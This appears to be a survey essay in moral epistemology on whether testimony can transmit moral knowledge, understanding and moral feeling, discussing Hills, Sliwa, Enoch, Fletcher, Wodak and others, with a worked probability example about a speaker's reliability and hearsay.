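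These examples rely on Williamson's view that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the person could not easily have formed a false belief in a similar situation. Critics of moral knowledge point out that someone who grew up in a society that accepted slavery would probably have accepted it too. Williamson replies that someone raised among people who were certain the earth is flat would have believed them, and nobody concludes that we don't know the earth is round. The mere possibility of a bad upbringing doesn't make a belief unsafe. By the same standard, Joan can learn from Anna if Anna would not easily have called Helen's warning wrong when it wasn't. If Anna was guessing, Joan doesn't know, even if the guess was right.

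Paulina Sliwa argues against a principle she calls "No Testimony", which holds that there is something wrong when a mature person relies on testimony for her moral beliefs, even if she knows that the speaker is reliable. Sliwa is one of the optimists who think that in obvious cases, such as burning cats for fun, the problem is the person's earlier ignorance. She adds that relying on one person's word about a controversial question is a bad idea on any subject. Fileva asks which moral questions are left for testimony to answer, since every moral question seems to be either controversial or not. But a question can be hard for one person without being controversial. Joan can't decide about Helen's warning, perhaps because she likes both Helen and Martin, though most people who heard the story might agree about it. Sliwa can say that it is reasonable to ask a friend about this kind of question.

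Zhuang (2024), a more recent optimist, proposes in *Moral testimony* that a person may accept a moral judgement when she can reasonably expect that she would have reached the same or a similar one herself. In his example, a man wonders whether it is wrong to download films for free. A friend who shares his moral outlook has thought hard about it and says that it is, and he believes her. She saves him some work, and he still relies on his own standards. Zhuang concedes that two bad people could meet the condition by agreeing with each other. The proposal also does not help someone whose own judgement is poor and who needs to hear things he would not have worked out for himself.

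### The credentials problem

You can fairly easily find out whether a friend is good at directions, because you either reach the stadium or you don't. Anyone who keeps a diary can check a weather forecaster's record. To check Anna's record on moral questions, Joan would have to know which of Anna's past verdicts were true, which requires moral verdicts of her own. If Joan's judgement is good enough to assess Anna's verdicts, she may not need Anna, and if it isn't, her assessment is unreliable. This is the credentials problem. Reisner and Van Weelden report that Michael Cholbi concludes from such difficulties that there are no identifiable moral experts. McGrath accepts that there can be moral experts but also thinks they are especially hard to identify.

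Fileva replies that Joan only needs someone she can justifiably regard as more reliable than she is, not a certified expert, and that most people know somebody wiser than they are, at least about some part of life. The reply helps, because being more reliable than Joan is a much lower standard than being a moral authority, but Joan still has to know that Anna meets that lower standard.

David Enoch defends deferring to others' moral judgements in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). In his main example, as Fritz retells it, emotion easily sways Enoch's judgement about military action, while a colleague of his judges more carefully. They have often disagreed at first about whether a particular operation was permissible, and over time Enoch has come round to his colleague's view. So he has good reason to think his colleague will be right next time. If a new war is about to start, the danger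 of supporting something terrible seems to outweigh whatever is valuable about making up his own mind.

Enoch assesses his colleague's record by his own later judgement, which he has reason to think is better than his judgement in the heat of the moment. This partly avoids the credentials problem, since a person who judges a question badly today can judge it well in six months. But Enoch might have come to agree with his colleague because the colleague was persuasive, or because they both read the same newspapers. If his later judgement is badly wrong, he will choose an adviser who shares its faults.

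Williamson describes a similar check by a whole community. People often consult a woman of wide experience about difficult conflicts, and her advice has generally led to outcomes that almost everyone later regards as fair and reasonable. It doesn't seem crazy to think she is unusually wise and to follow her advice without second-guessing it. A community is harder to fool than one man, because its members have different interests and will notice different mistakes. But if the whole community thinks some people don't count, it will also think well of an adviser who ignores them.

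Peter, the man in Karen Jones's *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999) who has to rely on women's word about sexism, is in a stronger position than he might seem. Suppose that he shares a house with several women, and they object to a prospective lodger as sexist. Peter talked to the man for an hour and saw nothing wrong. He can't check their verdict by looking harder, because he doesn't know what to look for. But he can remember other men about whom the women were uneasy, and who later did something so crude that even he noticed. He can also see that the women agree with one another without having conferred. He has good evidence both that he misses things and that they don't. (Laurence Thomas has defended a related duty of deference to people who have suffered a wrong.)

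Peter's check works because "he is sexist" is partly a prediction about how the lodger will behave. "Eating meat is wrong" and Anna's verdict on Helen make no such prediction, so Jones's example does not fully solve the credentials problem for bare verdicts such as "wrong". It does show that the problem is worse for some moral claims than for others. Jones and Schroeter (2016), in *Moral Expertise*, argue that the case against moral experts looks stronger than it is because philosophers have concentrated on overall verdicts about what is right. Someone may be an excellent judge of sexism, or of what a dying patient's family can bear to hear, without being a good judge of everything, and a reputation for good judgment in one such area is easier to establish than a reputation for moral wisdom in general.

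### How much should Joan believe?

A simple calculation shows how much the credentials problem matters. Suppose that before asking Anna, Joan thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that Helen acted wrongly. Suppose too that Anna is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever way the truth lies. Imagine 100 questions like this one. In 30 of them the act is wrong, and Anna condemns 27 of those acts. In the other 70 the act is acceptable, and she condemns 7 of those. So she condemns 34 acts altogether, and 27 of them really are wrong. Having heard Anna's verdict, Joan should raise her probability to 27/34, or about 0.79. In the usual notation:

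0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

Now suppose that Joan can't tell how good a judge Anna is. She thinks it equally likely that Anna is right 90 per cent of the time and that Anna does no better than a coin toss. For a single verdict, this is the same as relying on someone who is right 70 per cent of the time. Such a person would condemn 21 of the 30 wrong acts and 21 of the 70 acceptable ones, so Joan's probability that the act is wrong rises only to 0.5, even if Anna is as good a judge as before. If Joan instead thought it equally likely that Anna is right 90 per cent of the time and that she is wrong 90 per cent of the time, Anna's verdict should not change Joan's view at all.

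A track record can make up much of the loss. Suppose again that Anna is either 90 per cent reliable or no better than a coin, and that Joan remembers five earlier moral questions that Anna got right. A 90 per cent judge gets five out of five about 59 per cent of the time, while a coin does so about 3 per cent of the time. Joan should now be about 95 per cent confident that Anna is the good judge, and Anna's verdict on Helen raises Joan's probability to about 0.76. But this assumes that Joan was right about the five earlier questions. If she and Anna have the same blind spot, their agreement on those questions may only show that they think alike.

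Hearsay weakens testimony in a different way. Suppose Anna is known to be 90 per cent reliable, but Joan hears Anna's verdict only from Tom, who reports it correctly 90 per cent of the time, with errors independent of hers. What Joan hears is true if Anna and Tom are both right, or if both are wrong and their mistakes cancel out. The probability of this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. Joan's probability then rises from 0.3 to about 0.66, whereas hearing from Anna directly would have raised it to 0.79. Adding a third, equally reliable person to the chain would lower it to about 0.57, and a long enough chain would leave it close to 0.3.

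| What Joan hears | Her probability that Helen acted wrongly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Anna, known to be 90% reliable | 0.79 |
| Anna's verdict through Tom, each link 90% reliable | 0.66 |
| Anna, equally likely to be 90% reliable or at chance | 0.50 |
| Anna and Tom, each 90% reliable and judging independently | 0.97 |

In the last row, Tom has thought about the question himself and agrees with Anna. Independent agreement like his strengthens a verdict, while repetition makes it less reliable, and a listener may not be able to tell which one they are hearing. If Tom tells Joan that warning people was wrong, but is only repeating what Anna has already told Joan, he adds no support for the verdict. Writing avoids some of the loss because five people can forward Helen's letter without changing a word, but the errors return if each of them sends a summary instead.

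The same calculations apply to non-moral questions, such as whether the stadium is on 21st Street, as McShane's thesis would lead us to expect, although Joan can more easily find out who is reliable about streets. But a high probability is not the same as knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery can be almost certain that she will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows it. On Williamson's view, whether Joan knows depends on how easily Anna could have been wrong about this particular question, and an overall figure of 90 per cent doesn't settle that.

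### Speakers who do not know

Tom passes on Anna's verdict whether or not he agrees with it. The epistemologist Jennifer Lackey thinks that a speaker can give a hearer knowledge he doesn't have himself, though it is natural to think he can't, just as he can't give away money he doesn't have. Her best-known example is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who admits that the scientific evidence is against her and says that her belief rests on faith. Stella thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable books and prepares careful notes. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her.

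Stella doesn't believe what she told her pupils, so she doesn't know it. Lackey thinks the pupils do know it, because what they heard was reliable. Stella would have told them something else if the evidence had been different. If Lackey is right, the hearer's knowledge depends on the reliability of what the speaker says, not on the speaker's state of mind.

The same thing could happen with a moral verdict. Suppose a personnel officer thinks a manager's jokes about a junior colleague were harmless, but a panel that heard from everyone involved has concluded that they were wrong. The officer believes it is her job to report the panel's conclusion, so she tells a new employee that the jokes were wrong, and he believes her. If the panel knew that the jokes were wrong, he may now know it too, even though she does not. Hutton's Barney, who can't share other people's emotions, could pass on Helen's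 verdict about Martin in the same way.

Someone who thinks that knowledge has to come from a knower can accept much of this and say that the pupils learned about evolution from the scientists, while Stella merely delivered the message. Her case shows that one person in a chain of testimony can lack the knowledge, but not that everyone in it can. So it leaves open whether a moral verdict could become knowledge if nobody behind it had ever known it.

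The officer is also reliable only about what the panel decided. If the new employee asks her about a joke the panel never considered, she will have to use her own judgement, and she thought the first jokes were harmless.

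## Can testimony pass on an understanding of why an act is wrong?

The new employee may know from the personnel officer that the manager's jokes were wrong. He can't use that knowledge to judge the next joke unless he also knows what was wrong with the first ones. Alison Hills thinks gaps like this explain what is wrong with moral deference. She allows that a person can gain moral knowledge by trusting someone else's word, but thinks they usually can't gain moral understanding that way.

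Hills's best-known example is Eleanor, the meat-eater in Brick's surveys. In the original story, from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Eleanor takes her friend's word that eating meat is wrong instead of thinking the matter through. If eating meat is wrong, she has a true belief from a good source, but Hills thinks Eleanor formed it badly.

### Six abilities

Hills holds that to understand why an act is wrong, a person must judge that it is wrong, correctly identify what makes it wrong, and grasp the connection between the two. Dishaw (2024) observes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that most recent work shares Hills's assumption that moral understanding means understanding why a moral claim is true.

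"Grasps" is vague, so Hills breaks it down into six abilities, all of which a person needs to at least some extent. Her story gives no reason why eating meat is wrong, so suppose the reason is that it makes animals suffer for a pleasure people could do without. The table shows how Eleanor does when her friend gives only the verdict and when her friend adds this reason. The new case is buying eggs from caged hens.

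| Ability | Eleanor hears only the verdict | Eleanor also hears the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong | Probably, but nobody has given her one | Yes, if she follows her friend |
| Explain it in her own words | No | Probably |
| Conclude from the suffering that eating meat is wrong | Perhaps, but she hasn't done so | Yes, though perhaps from memory |
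| Conclude from the hens' suffering that buying the eggs is wrong | Perhaps, but she hasn't done so | Not guaranteed |
| Given that eating meat is wrong, say why | Only if she works it out | Yes, though perhaps from memory |
| Given that buying the eggs is wrong, say why | Only if she works it out | Not guaranteed |

If Eleanor is told only that eating meat is wrong, she may already have some of these abilities, since most adults can follow an argument about animal suffering. But she has made no judgement about why eating meat is wrong, so she doesn't understand why.

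Hearing the reason helps Eleanor a great deal, though some of the improvement may be superficial. With a good memory, she could say why eating meat is wrong just by repeating her friend's sentence. She can't do that with the eggs, because her friend never mentioned them. She also has to notice when the reason stops applying. Mussels may feel nothing, so if she has understood the reason, she will wonder whether she may eat them. If she has only learned the sentence, she can only ask whether mussels count as meat.

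Hills thinks people can know why an act is wrong without understanding why. She compares understanding to know-how, such as how to swim or ride a bicycle, which people develop through practice and can't easily learn from an explanation.

Eleanor could do some of her practice on paper. Her friend could write to her about eggs, leather and mussels, and ask what she thinks of each before giving an answer. Hills (2015) notes in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* that Kant recommended something similar for teaching ethics: the teacher should draw out the pupil's understanding with questions, not lecture. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, distinguishes teaching that gives pupils second-hand knowledge from teaching that results in first-hand knowledge. The friend's letter might lead to first-hand knowledge, provided that Eleanor answers the questions.

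### Taking the reasons on trust

Someone who is told why an act is wrong may still be deferring to the speaker. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* (2020), Kenneth Boyd discusses Andreas Mogensen's example of Danielle, whose friend tells her that a war is unjust and why. If Danielle just trusts her friend on both points, she seems to depend on her friend's moral views as much as if she had been told only that the war is unjust. However, even a brief reason can make deference less troubling. According to Jones and Schroeter, in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* (2014), it is much less clear that anything is amiss when someone accepts that an act is wrong because it is unjust than when she accepts only that it is wrong.

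In *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, Croce (2019) describes Emily, who has published widely on ethics, telling a first-year student that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. He believes her, so he knows why it is wrong, but he may not see how anyone can steal a paragraph that its author still has. Croce adds that Emily could list every reason people have for condemning plagiarism, and the student could believe them all without seeing how any of them supports the conclusion. Similarly, patients sometimes believe a doctor's explanation of why acid reflux can make asthma worse without understanding it.

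Paulina Sliwa disagrees in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017). On her view, as Croce explains it, understanding why plagiarism is wrong is just knowing enough about it. Emily knows what intellectual property is and how plagiarism differs from breach of copyright. If she told the student enough of this, perhaps over several conversations, he would understand too. Croce replies that it is hard to say how much would be enough, and that no amount of information guarantees the student will make the connection.

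Croce thinks that whether testimony can pass on this understanding depends on how hard the connection is to make. If a friend says she must leave Rome today because she has a wedding in London tomorrow, anyone who follows the sentence understands why she must go. A student who already has the idea that people can own words will understand Emily just as quickly, but a small child won't. This seems right, and it is good news for Helen. Joan needs no practice to understand why it was wrong of Martin to invent a child's operation to get money, though she may have to think harder about why it was worse than the burglary.

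Hills also thinks that people can understand why something is wrong without knowing that it is. Someone might read, in a textbook full of errors, that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths. The book is too unreliable for the reader to know from it that Pol Pot was evil, but the reader can still understand why he was. If Hills is right, the credentials problem is less serious for reasons than for verdicts given without them. A reader who doesn't know whether to trust a writer can still gain understanding from the writer's reasons, as long as they are true.

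Some people may have moral understanding that they can't put into words. Sliwa describes Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to what matters. When someone asks her to explain, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. Julie fails Hills's test because she can't give explanations, but Sliwa thinks she has deep moral understanding. If Sliwa is right, people would have to learn that understanding by watching Julie.

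### Testimony that builds on what the hearer knows

Boyd thinks the problem is deference, not testimony as such. He calls testimony cooperative when what the hearer already grasps plays a significant part in what she learns from it. In one of his examples, Sarah knows that hitting her sister in an argument is wrong because it hurts her sister, but she has never thought about her brother this way, and she hits him to get a toy. Her mother tells her that hitting her brother is just as wrong as hitting her sister, and Sarah can fit this into what she already understands. In another example, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent animals. He orders cuttlefish in a restaurant, and his sister tells him he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart.

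The cuttlefish example doesn't seem to threaten pessimism. Sascha relies on his sister for a fact about cuttlefish and applies a principle he already holds, which all sides in the debate allow. Boyd answers that the sister also makes a moral claim. She does, but Sascha hardly needs it once he has the fact.

Sarah's mother gives her no such fact, so this case is a better test. Boyd says that the mother's word is a source of Sarah's understanding and not just a prompt for it. He contrasts Sarah with a logic student whose professor suggests a method of proof. Once the student has found the proof, she will still understand it even if she stops trusting the professor, whereas Boyd says Sarah would lose her understanding if she stopped trusting her mother.

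That is hard to accept. If Sarah sees that her brother's pain is a reason not to hit him, just as her sister's pain is a reason not to hit her sister, she no longer needs her mother's word for it. If she would drop the idea as soon as she distrusted her mother, she doesn't seem to understand why it is true. So the mother is probably more like the professor than Boyd allows. But she has still helped Sarah understand something new with a single sentence, and a writer who did the same for a reader would have done well.

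Boyd's account also explains why the same words can give one person understanding but not another. In an example from Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), Sam sees a child drowning but doesn't want to ruin his expensive new suit. He phones a friend to ask what to do, and the friend tells him to save the child, so he does. Boyd points out that Sam might be stuck again if the next person drowning were a short adult, or if Sam were wearing a cheaper suit. Sam lacks the background to learn more from his friend than what to do this time.

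### Character and moral worth

Hills thinks understanding is valuable partly because it lets people judge cases nobody has told them about. She also thinks it affects a person's character and the moral worth of their actions, meaning the credit they deserve for doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third shopkeeper, who means well but gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. The reasons that make it right play no part in his choice, so she thinks his action lacks moral worth too.

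In a more serious example, a very ill woman asks a friend to help her kill herself. The friend doesn't know what to do, so he asks his priest, whom he rightly admires, and does what the priest says. Both men may now know what is right, but only the priest has responded to the reasons. According to Hills, a fully virtuous person responds to moral reasons in her judgements as well as in her actions and feelings. She is willing to take advice and talk a problem through, but she tends not to accept a verdict on someone's word alone. In a passage that Sliwa quotes, Hills concludes that mature adults have strong reasons to think about moral questions for themselves, and that "refusing to do so is unacceptable".

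Hills defends the exception for adults with poor judgement by comparing them to someone who can't stop at one glass of wine, and so shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who can. She makes another exception for people who lack experiences that good judgement requires, but she doesn't say which experiences.

Julia Markovits argues that acting on testimony can have moral worth. A patient whose doctor recommends a medicine has a good reason to take it, and if he takes it for that reason, he seems to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that only the doctor responds to the facts about the medicine, and that Markovits can't easily account for the similar difference between a moral adviser and the person who follows her advice. That difference shows only that the adviser deserves more credit. The man in Williamson's example, who asks for a verdict because he fears favouring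 himself, also responds to a moral reason, though not the one that settles his problem.

### A state like belief

Hills's advice to adults may seem irrational, because beliefs should respond to evidence and a reliable person's word is evidence. If moral judgements are beliefs, it seems they should respond to it too. Hills uses a sales tax as an example. If a well-informed person says how much money a one per cent increase would raise, we should believe her. But if she says the increase would be morally wrong, many of us would ask why and then make up our own minds.

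Hills suggests that a moral judgement may be a "ulief", a state like belief but with a different aim. Uliefs can be true or false, they can contradict one another, and people can reason from them and act on them. But ordinary belief aims at knowledge, whereas a ulief aims at a judgement that the person reaches through her own moral understanding. It therefore responds only to evidence about the reasons why something is right or wrong. For example, a sales tax may be unjust because it takes a higher share from people who are worse off. An expert's statement that the tax is unjust isn't part of what makes it unjust, so it doesn't help someone form a ulief.

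Hills applies the idea to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they thought were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 65 per cent went to 450 volts despite the screams. On one interpretation, they took the experimenter's calm as a sign that continuing was acceptable. Hills suggests that they believed this on his authority, but that the screams also led them to form the ulief that it was wrong, and that this is why they hesitated and protested. Hills may be right, but they could also have hesitated because they had two conflicting ordinary beliefs, or a belief that conflicted with a desire not to hurt anyone.

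The proposal explains how someone can sensibly set testimony aside while she works out a moral question, much as she might avoid looking up the answer to a crossword clue. It is less convincing when she has to act. Suppose Joan has thought carefully and decided that Helen was right to warn people, and then Anna, who is right nine times out of ten, says that Helen was wrong. Anna gives no reasons, so Joan's ulief should stay the same, although an ordinary belief should move towards Anna's view. Hills thinks it is morally important to act on uliefs. But if Joan is about to send out a warning of her own, it seems reckless for her to act on her ulief and disregard what Anna said.

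### Does deferring do any harm?

Even if Hills is right about the value of understanding, it doesn't follow that Eleanor should have refused her friend's verdict. She didn't understand why eating meat is wrong before she asked, so she lost no understanding by believing her friend. The value of understanding gives her a reason to keep thinking about it afterwards, and she may find the explanation more easily now that she knows what she has to explain. If she had already understood, her friend's agreement would have done no harm and might have stopped her from arguing herself out of a correct view. Hills comes close to accepting that the value of understanding is no reason to refuse a verdict. Discussing Robert Howell's view that deference is bad for a person's character, she asks why someone shouldn't take a true judgement on trust as a first step.

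Hills's later paper suggests the reply that people find it hard to think a question through when they already believe they have the answer. This psychological claim is probably true of some people. But Hills also cites a study by Hussar and Harris of vegetarian children under ten whose families ate meat. The children tended to give animal welfare as their reason. They had presumably grown up with their families' view that eating meat was fine, and it hadn't stopped them from thinking again, although Hills notes that they may have taken the idea from someone outside the family.

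Deferring can also be a form of practice. Sliwa compares learning to distinguish fair from unfair treatment to learning to read X-rays. Trainees have to see a lot of X-rays, and it makes sense for them to ask a more experienced colleague when they are unsure about one. If Eleanor asks her friend about one case after another, she may start to see what the verdicts have in common.

A milder pessimism can accept all this. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, argues that there is no distinctive puzzle of moral testimony. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, replies that pessimists should call reliance on it only pro tanto bad, meaning that something counts against it, even if other considerations outweigh that. He accepts that a virtuous person will sometimes properly rely on other people's views about morally charged matters. His view fits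 the lukewarm reactions to Eleanor in Brick's surveys better than Hills's word "unacceptable" does. But perhaps only Eleanor's need to ask is regrettable, and her relying on the answer is not bad.

### Understanding without feeling

None of Hills's six abilities requires feeling. She thinks a virtuous person's emotions and desires also respond to moral reasons, but she doesn't count this as part of understanding. Barney, who can't share other people's emotions, could in principle follow an explanation of why Martin wronged Helen, put it in his own words and apply it to another borrower. So on Hills's account, written reasons and enough written practice could give him moral understanding, and a written exam could test for it, in him or in a language model. Other philosophers, including Laura Callahan, treat emotion as part of moral understanding. Sliwa objects that Hills's abilities can't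 explain why first-personal experience matters.

Someone can also have these abilities and still fail to notice a wrong or to sense how serious it is. Barney can conclude that a man did wrong if someone tells him that the man invented an emergency to get a loan. But nobody told Helen that the operation was invented, and she had to find that out for herself. Sliwa points out that some moral philosophers reason well about equality but miss the gender inequality in front of them. Barney could explain why the fraud and the burglary were both wrong without knowing which was worse.

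## Can testimony pass on the feeling that goes with a moral judgement?

Barney feels nothing about Martin's fraud, however much he reads about it. People with ordinary emotions may not feel much either if all they hear is a verdict. Suppose that before Helen's letter arrives, a neighbour tells Joan that Martin once did something wrong, but doesn't say what. Joan may well believe him, but she is unlikely to feel indignant, because she doesn't know what Martin did.

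Fletcher builds his explanation of the problem with moral deference on cases like this. He argues that moral sentiments, such as anger, blame, guilt and resentment, are at least difficult to form on pure, direct testimony. He accepts that hearing a report sometimes causes such a feeling, but denies that a person can rationally form it on that basis alone.

He gives three reasons. First, moral sentiments respond to features of their object. People get angry with a colleague because he left them to do his share of the work, and someone who knows nothing about what he did has nothing to be angry about. Second, a person who has such a feeling thinks its object deserves it. If a man's bigotry disgusts her, she thinks his behaviour calls for disgust, and she treats her disgust as evidence that he acted wrongly. Third, people have less rational control over their sentiments than over their beliefs.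 Nobody can resent an arbitrary stranger at will, even to prevent a disaster. Anger often fades when we learn that the other person was defending himself, but guilt can persist long after someone has decided that she did nothing wrong.

Fletcher's two cases involve different obstacles. The hearer who knows only that his friend's cousin "did something immoral" is in the same position as Joan. He may realise that he would be angry if he knew the details, without actually being angry. Similarly, someone who hears only that Colin is admirable may believe it, and perhaps know it, without admiring Colin. In the death penalty case, the hearer already has all the facts, and his feelings about executions, or his settled lack of them, have always seemed right to him. The speaker gives him no reason to think that anything has distorted his feelings, so they will probably stay as they are. Fletcher compares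 him to someone who finds a dish disgusting and hears from an expert critic that it is delicious. Even if she accepts that her disgust is unwarranted, the dish will probably still disgust her.

Fletcher thinks this explains, as Hills's appeal to understanding does not, why pure, direct moral deference is very rare and why a moral view that someone holds only on another person's word sounds half-hearted. It is hard to believe that people avoid deferring because they have all noticed that it would leave them without moral understanding. But such deference may be rare simply because hearers can usually guess the reasons behind a verdict.

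### What a moral judgement is

If moral judgements consist partly of feelings, a hearer who can't form the feeling can't fully form the judgement. Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs, and many of them identify the judgements with sentiments. On that view, a man who can't feel blame towards executioners on a friend's word can't judge the death penalty wrong on her word either. Some philosophers had suggested that non-cognitivists could explain the trouble with moral testimony by denying that there is any moral knowledge to pass on. Fletcher's explanation is better for them, since most non-cognitivists today don't deny that there is moral knowledge.

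Hybrid theorists think a moral judgement combines a belief with a sentiment. They can say that the friend's testimony gives the man the belief but not the sentiment.

Realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on how anyone feels, but some of them can still use Fletcher's thesis. They hold that to judge an act wrong is to believe that resentment or blame would be a fitting response to it. A man can form this belief on a friend's word without feeling any blame himself, and he then lacks a feeling he thinks is fitting. Fletcher calls this at least discord, and perhaps a kind of irrationality. Realists who see no connection between moral judgements and sentiments can't explain in this way why deference is odd.

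Non-cognitivism need not lead to pessimism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) points to Allan Gibbard, whose non-cognitivist theory of moral judgement is among the most prominent. Gibbard thinks that, in the right conditions, the fact that someone else finds a norm credible gives you some reason to accept it. So Fletcher's explanation depends on his claim about how sentiments form, not just on the idea that moral judgements differ from ordinary beliefs.

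A mismatch between belief and feeling can also occur without testimony. Fletcher mentions people who convince themselves that eating meat is wrong but can't blame anyone who does it. Someone like this does seem to have a problem, but "I thought about it and decided that eating meat is wrong" doesn't sound like a joke, whereas "It's wrong. Ruth told me" does. If the mismatch were all that made deference odd, the two remarks should sound equally odd, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

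### Beauty, disgust and shame

Kant made a similar claim about beauty. If a man doesn't find a building or a poem beautiful, Kant wrote, "a hundred voices all highly praising it" won't make him inwardly agree. On Fletcher's reading, Kant thought that a judgement of beauty must rest on a certain pleasure in the object, and other people's praise can't produce that pleasure.

Many philosophers explain the oddness of borrowed judgements about art by an acquaintance principle, which says that a person must experience a work for herself before she has a right to judge it. The principle explains why it is odd to call a painting beautiful without having seen it, but not why it is just as odd to look at a painting, feel no pleasure, and call it beautiful because a critic says so. Fletcher's account explains both cases, since neither person feels the pleasure. It also implies that a person needs as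 much acquaintance with a work as it takes for her to have the response.

Fletcher predicts that deference will seem odd wherever a judgement is closely connected with a feeling, and not elsewhere. His examples include the lovable, the sexy, the disgusting and the shameful. There is nothing odd about saying "*Soñoliento* means sleepy. Ruth told me" or "Hilary knows a lot about economics. Ruth told me."

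The prediction looks right for love and lust. It would be bizarre to find a man sexy solely because a reliable friend said he was. Disgust and shame are less clear. If someone says the soup is disgusting, the person next to her may put down his spoon and feel slightly sick, though perhaps he is imagining what might be wrong with it. A teenager may become ashamed of his coat the moment a classmate calls it embarrassing. But shame is partly about how other people see us, so her remark gives him something to be ashamed of as well as a verdict on it. Fletcher could say that neither case involves pure deference, but it would then be hard to find a clear case to test.

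The comparison between morality and beauty fails once the speaker describes what she is judging. Anyone who hears what Martin did can judge that it was wrong, but someone could describe a painting for an hour without putting her listener in a position to judge that it is beautiful. Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, treats judging a painting one has only imagined from a rich description as a borderline case. Richard Wollheim, who gave the acquaintance principle its best-known formulation, drew the same contrast between morality and beauty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that moral judgement requires acquaintance, at least in the usual sense. In moral cases, words can often give a hearer the impression of an act's features that Fletcher thinks she needs before she can have feelings about it.

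### Disapproving on someone's word

David Enoch defends moral deference but agrees that something about it is odd, and his explanation is close to Fletcher's. Suppose a woman accepts on a friend's word that a war is wrong. Enoch thinks she will seem cold if she feels nothing about it. If she does feel something, he thinks she will still seem odd, because she is reacting to the bare fact that the war is wrong, whereas people normally react to what makes a war wrong, such as the killing.

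Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that a verdict can give a hearer a good reason to feel something. He focuses on approval and disapproval, which he treats as simple feelings, less specific than blame or appreciation. Philosophers usually compare a person who hears a verdict with a person who saw the act or the artwork for herself. Wodak thinks this is like testing whether burnt toast causes cancer by comparing people who eat it with people who smoke a pack a day. He thinks we should instead compare cases that differ only in whether the person hears a verdict.

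In Wodak's example, a highly reliable person called Wei tells you that they saw someone do something wrong, and you disapprove of the act. Xiao, who is just as reliable, tells you only that they saw someone do something, and you disapprove of that too. You seem to have less reason to disapprove in Xiao's case, and the only difference is that Xiao doesn't call the act wrong. Wodak concludes that Wei's testimony gives you some reason to disapprove. You would have less reason if Wei were less reliable.

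He then argues that the reason can be strong. If an extremely reliable person says that they saw someone do something evil and monstrous, your reason to disapprove seems much stronger than it was with Wei. People who witness a wrong themselves rarely study it for long before they disapprove. Wodak thinks that if their quick reaction can be justified, a reaction to an excellent witness's word can be too.

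Laughter is a problem for this method. A woman who hears a hilarious joke has a reason to laugh. Her friend, who hears only that someone said something funny, doesn't seem to have one. But if we compare him with someone who hears only that someone said something, it might look as if the friend has some reason to laugh. Wodak replies that the comparison has to produce an intuition, and that this one doesn't. He doesn't think the friend has more reason to laugh than the person who heard less.

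This reply leaves room for doubt. Hearing that a joke was funny is good evidence that laughter would have been fitting, but no reason to laugh. A critic could say that Wei's word is likewise good evidence that disapproval would be fitting, but no reason to disapprove. Disapproval probably lies between laughter and belief. It would be absurd for Joan to laugh at a joke she hasn't heard, but it doesn't seem absurd for her to feel a little cooler towards Martin because of what her neighbour said.

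Wodak adds that if he is right, Fletcher and Enoch haven't fully explained why deference seems odd. They say that it is odd to feel disapproval on someone's word, but they would still need to explain why it is odd to have a feeling that one has good reason to have. Fletcher could answer that people often can't feel what they have reason to feel. A man who reads about a famine has every reason to be distressed, but he may feel almost nothing. This would defend Fletcher's claim that the feelings are difficult to form, but not his claim that it would be irrational to form them on testimony alone. Wodak makes a good case that simple disapproval can be rational on testimony alone. Fletcher is more convincing about indignation and guilt, which usually concern something definite that someone did.

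### Feeling as part of understanding

Hills leaves feeling out of her six abilities, but several philosophers think that a person who understands a wrong must also respond to it in some way. Laura Callahan thinks moral understanding includes fitting emotions and motivation as well as things such as belief. If Callahan is right, Eleanor could explain perfectly well why eating meat is wrong and still not fully understand it, because she doesn't care.

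Nathan Howard argued in 2018 that moral understanding includes a state such as a desire. He thinks a person can know that some fact gives her a moral reason to act without being in a position to act for that reason. Barney might know that a child's fear is a reason to comfort the child, but do so only because he has learned a rule about frightened children. Howard would say that Barney needs a desire or something like it, not another fact about the child.

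Errol Lord accepts Hills's view of understanding but describes a further state, appreciative knowledge, which lets a person have the full range of fitting emotional and motivational reactions. He doesn't think appreciative knowledge requires understanding, because understanding takes intellectual skills that appreciation doesn't. Sliwa's Julie, who is kind but can't explain why she helps people, seems to have appreciative knowledge without understanding in Hills's sense. Barney could have that understanding without appreciative knowledge.

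Callahan would therefore say that a well-informed but unmoved reader doesn't fully understand, while Lord would say that he may understand but lacks another kind of knowledge. They agree that the explanation alone hasn't given him everything, and they disagree partly about how to use the word "understanding".

*The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* (2025) gives a more detailed theory of how feeling contributes to understanding. It starts from a non-moral example by David Bourget. Someone hears that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the earth, and so knows it, but she doesn't really take it in until someone holds a football next to an apple seed. The paper suggests that emotions do the same for moral truths. A person who has told a lie may know that it was wrong, but she grasps this when she feels guilty about it. The emotion has to fit what happened and be of the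 right strength. If someone suffers a gross injustice in an openly racist act and is only slightly frustrated, the theory implies that she hasn't fully grasped what was done to her.

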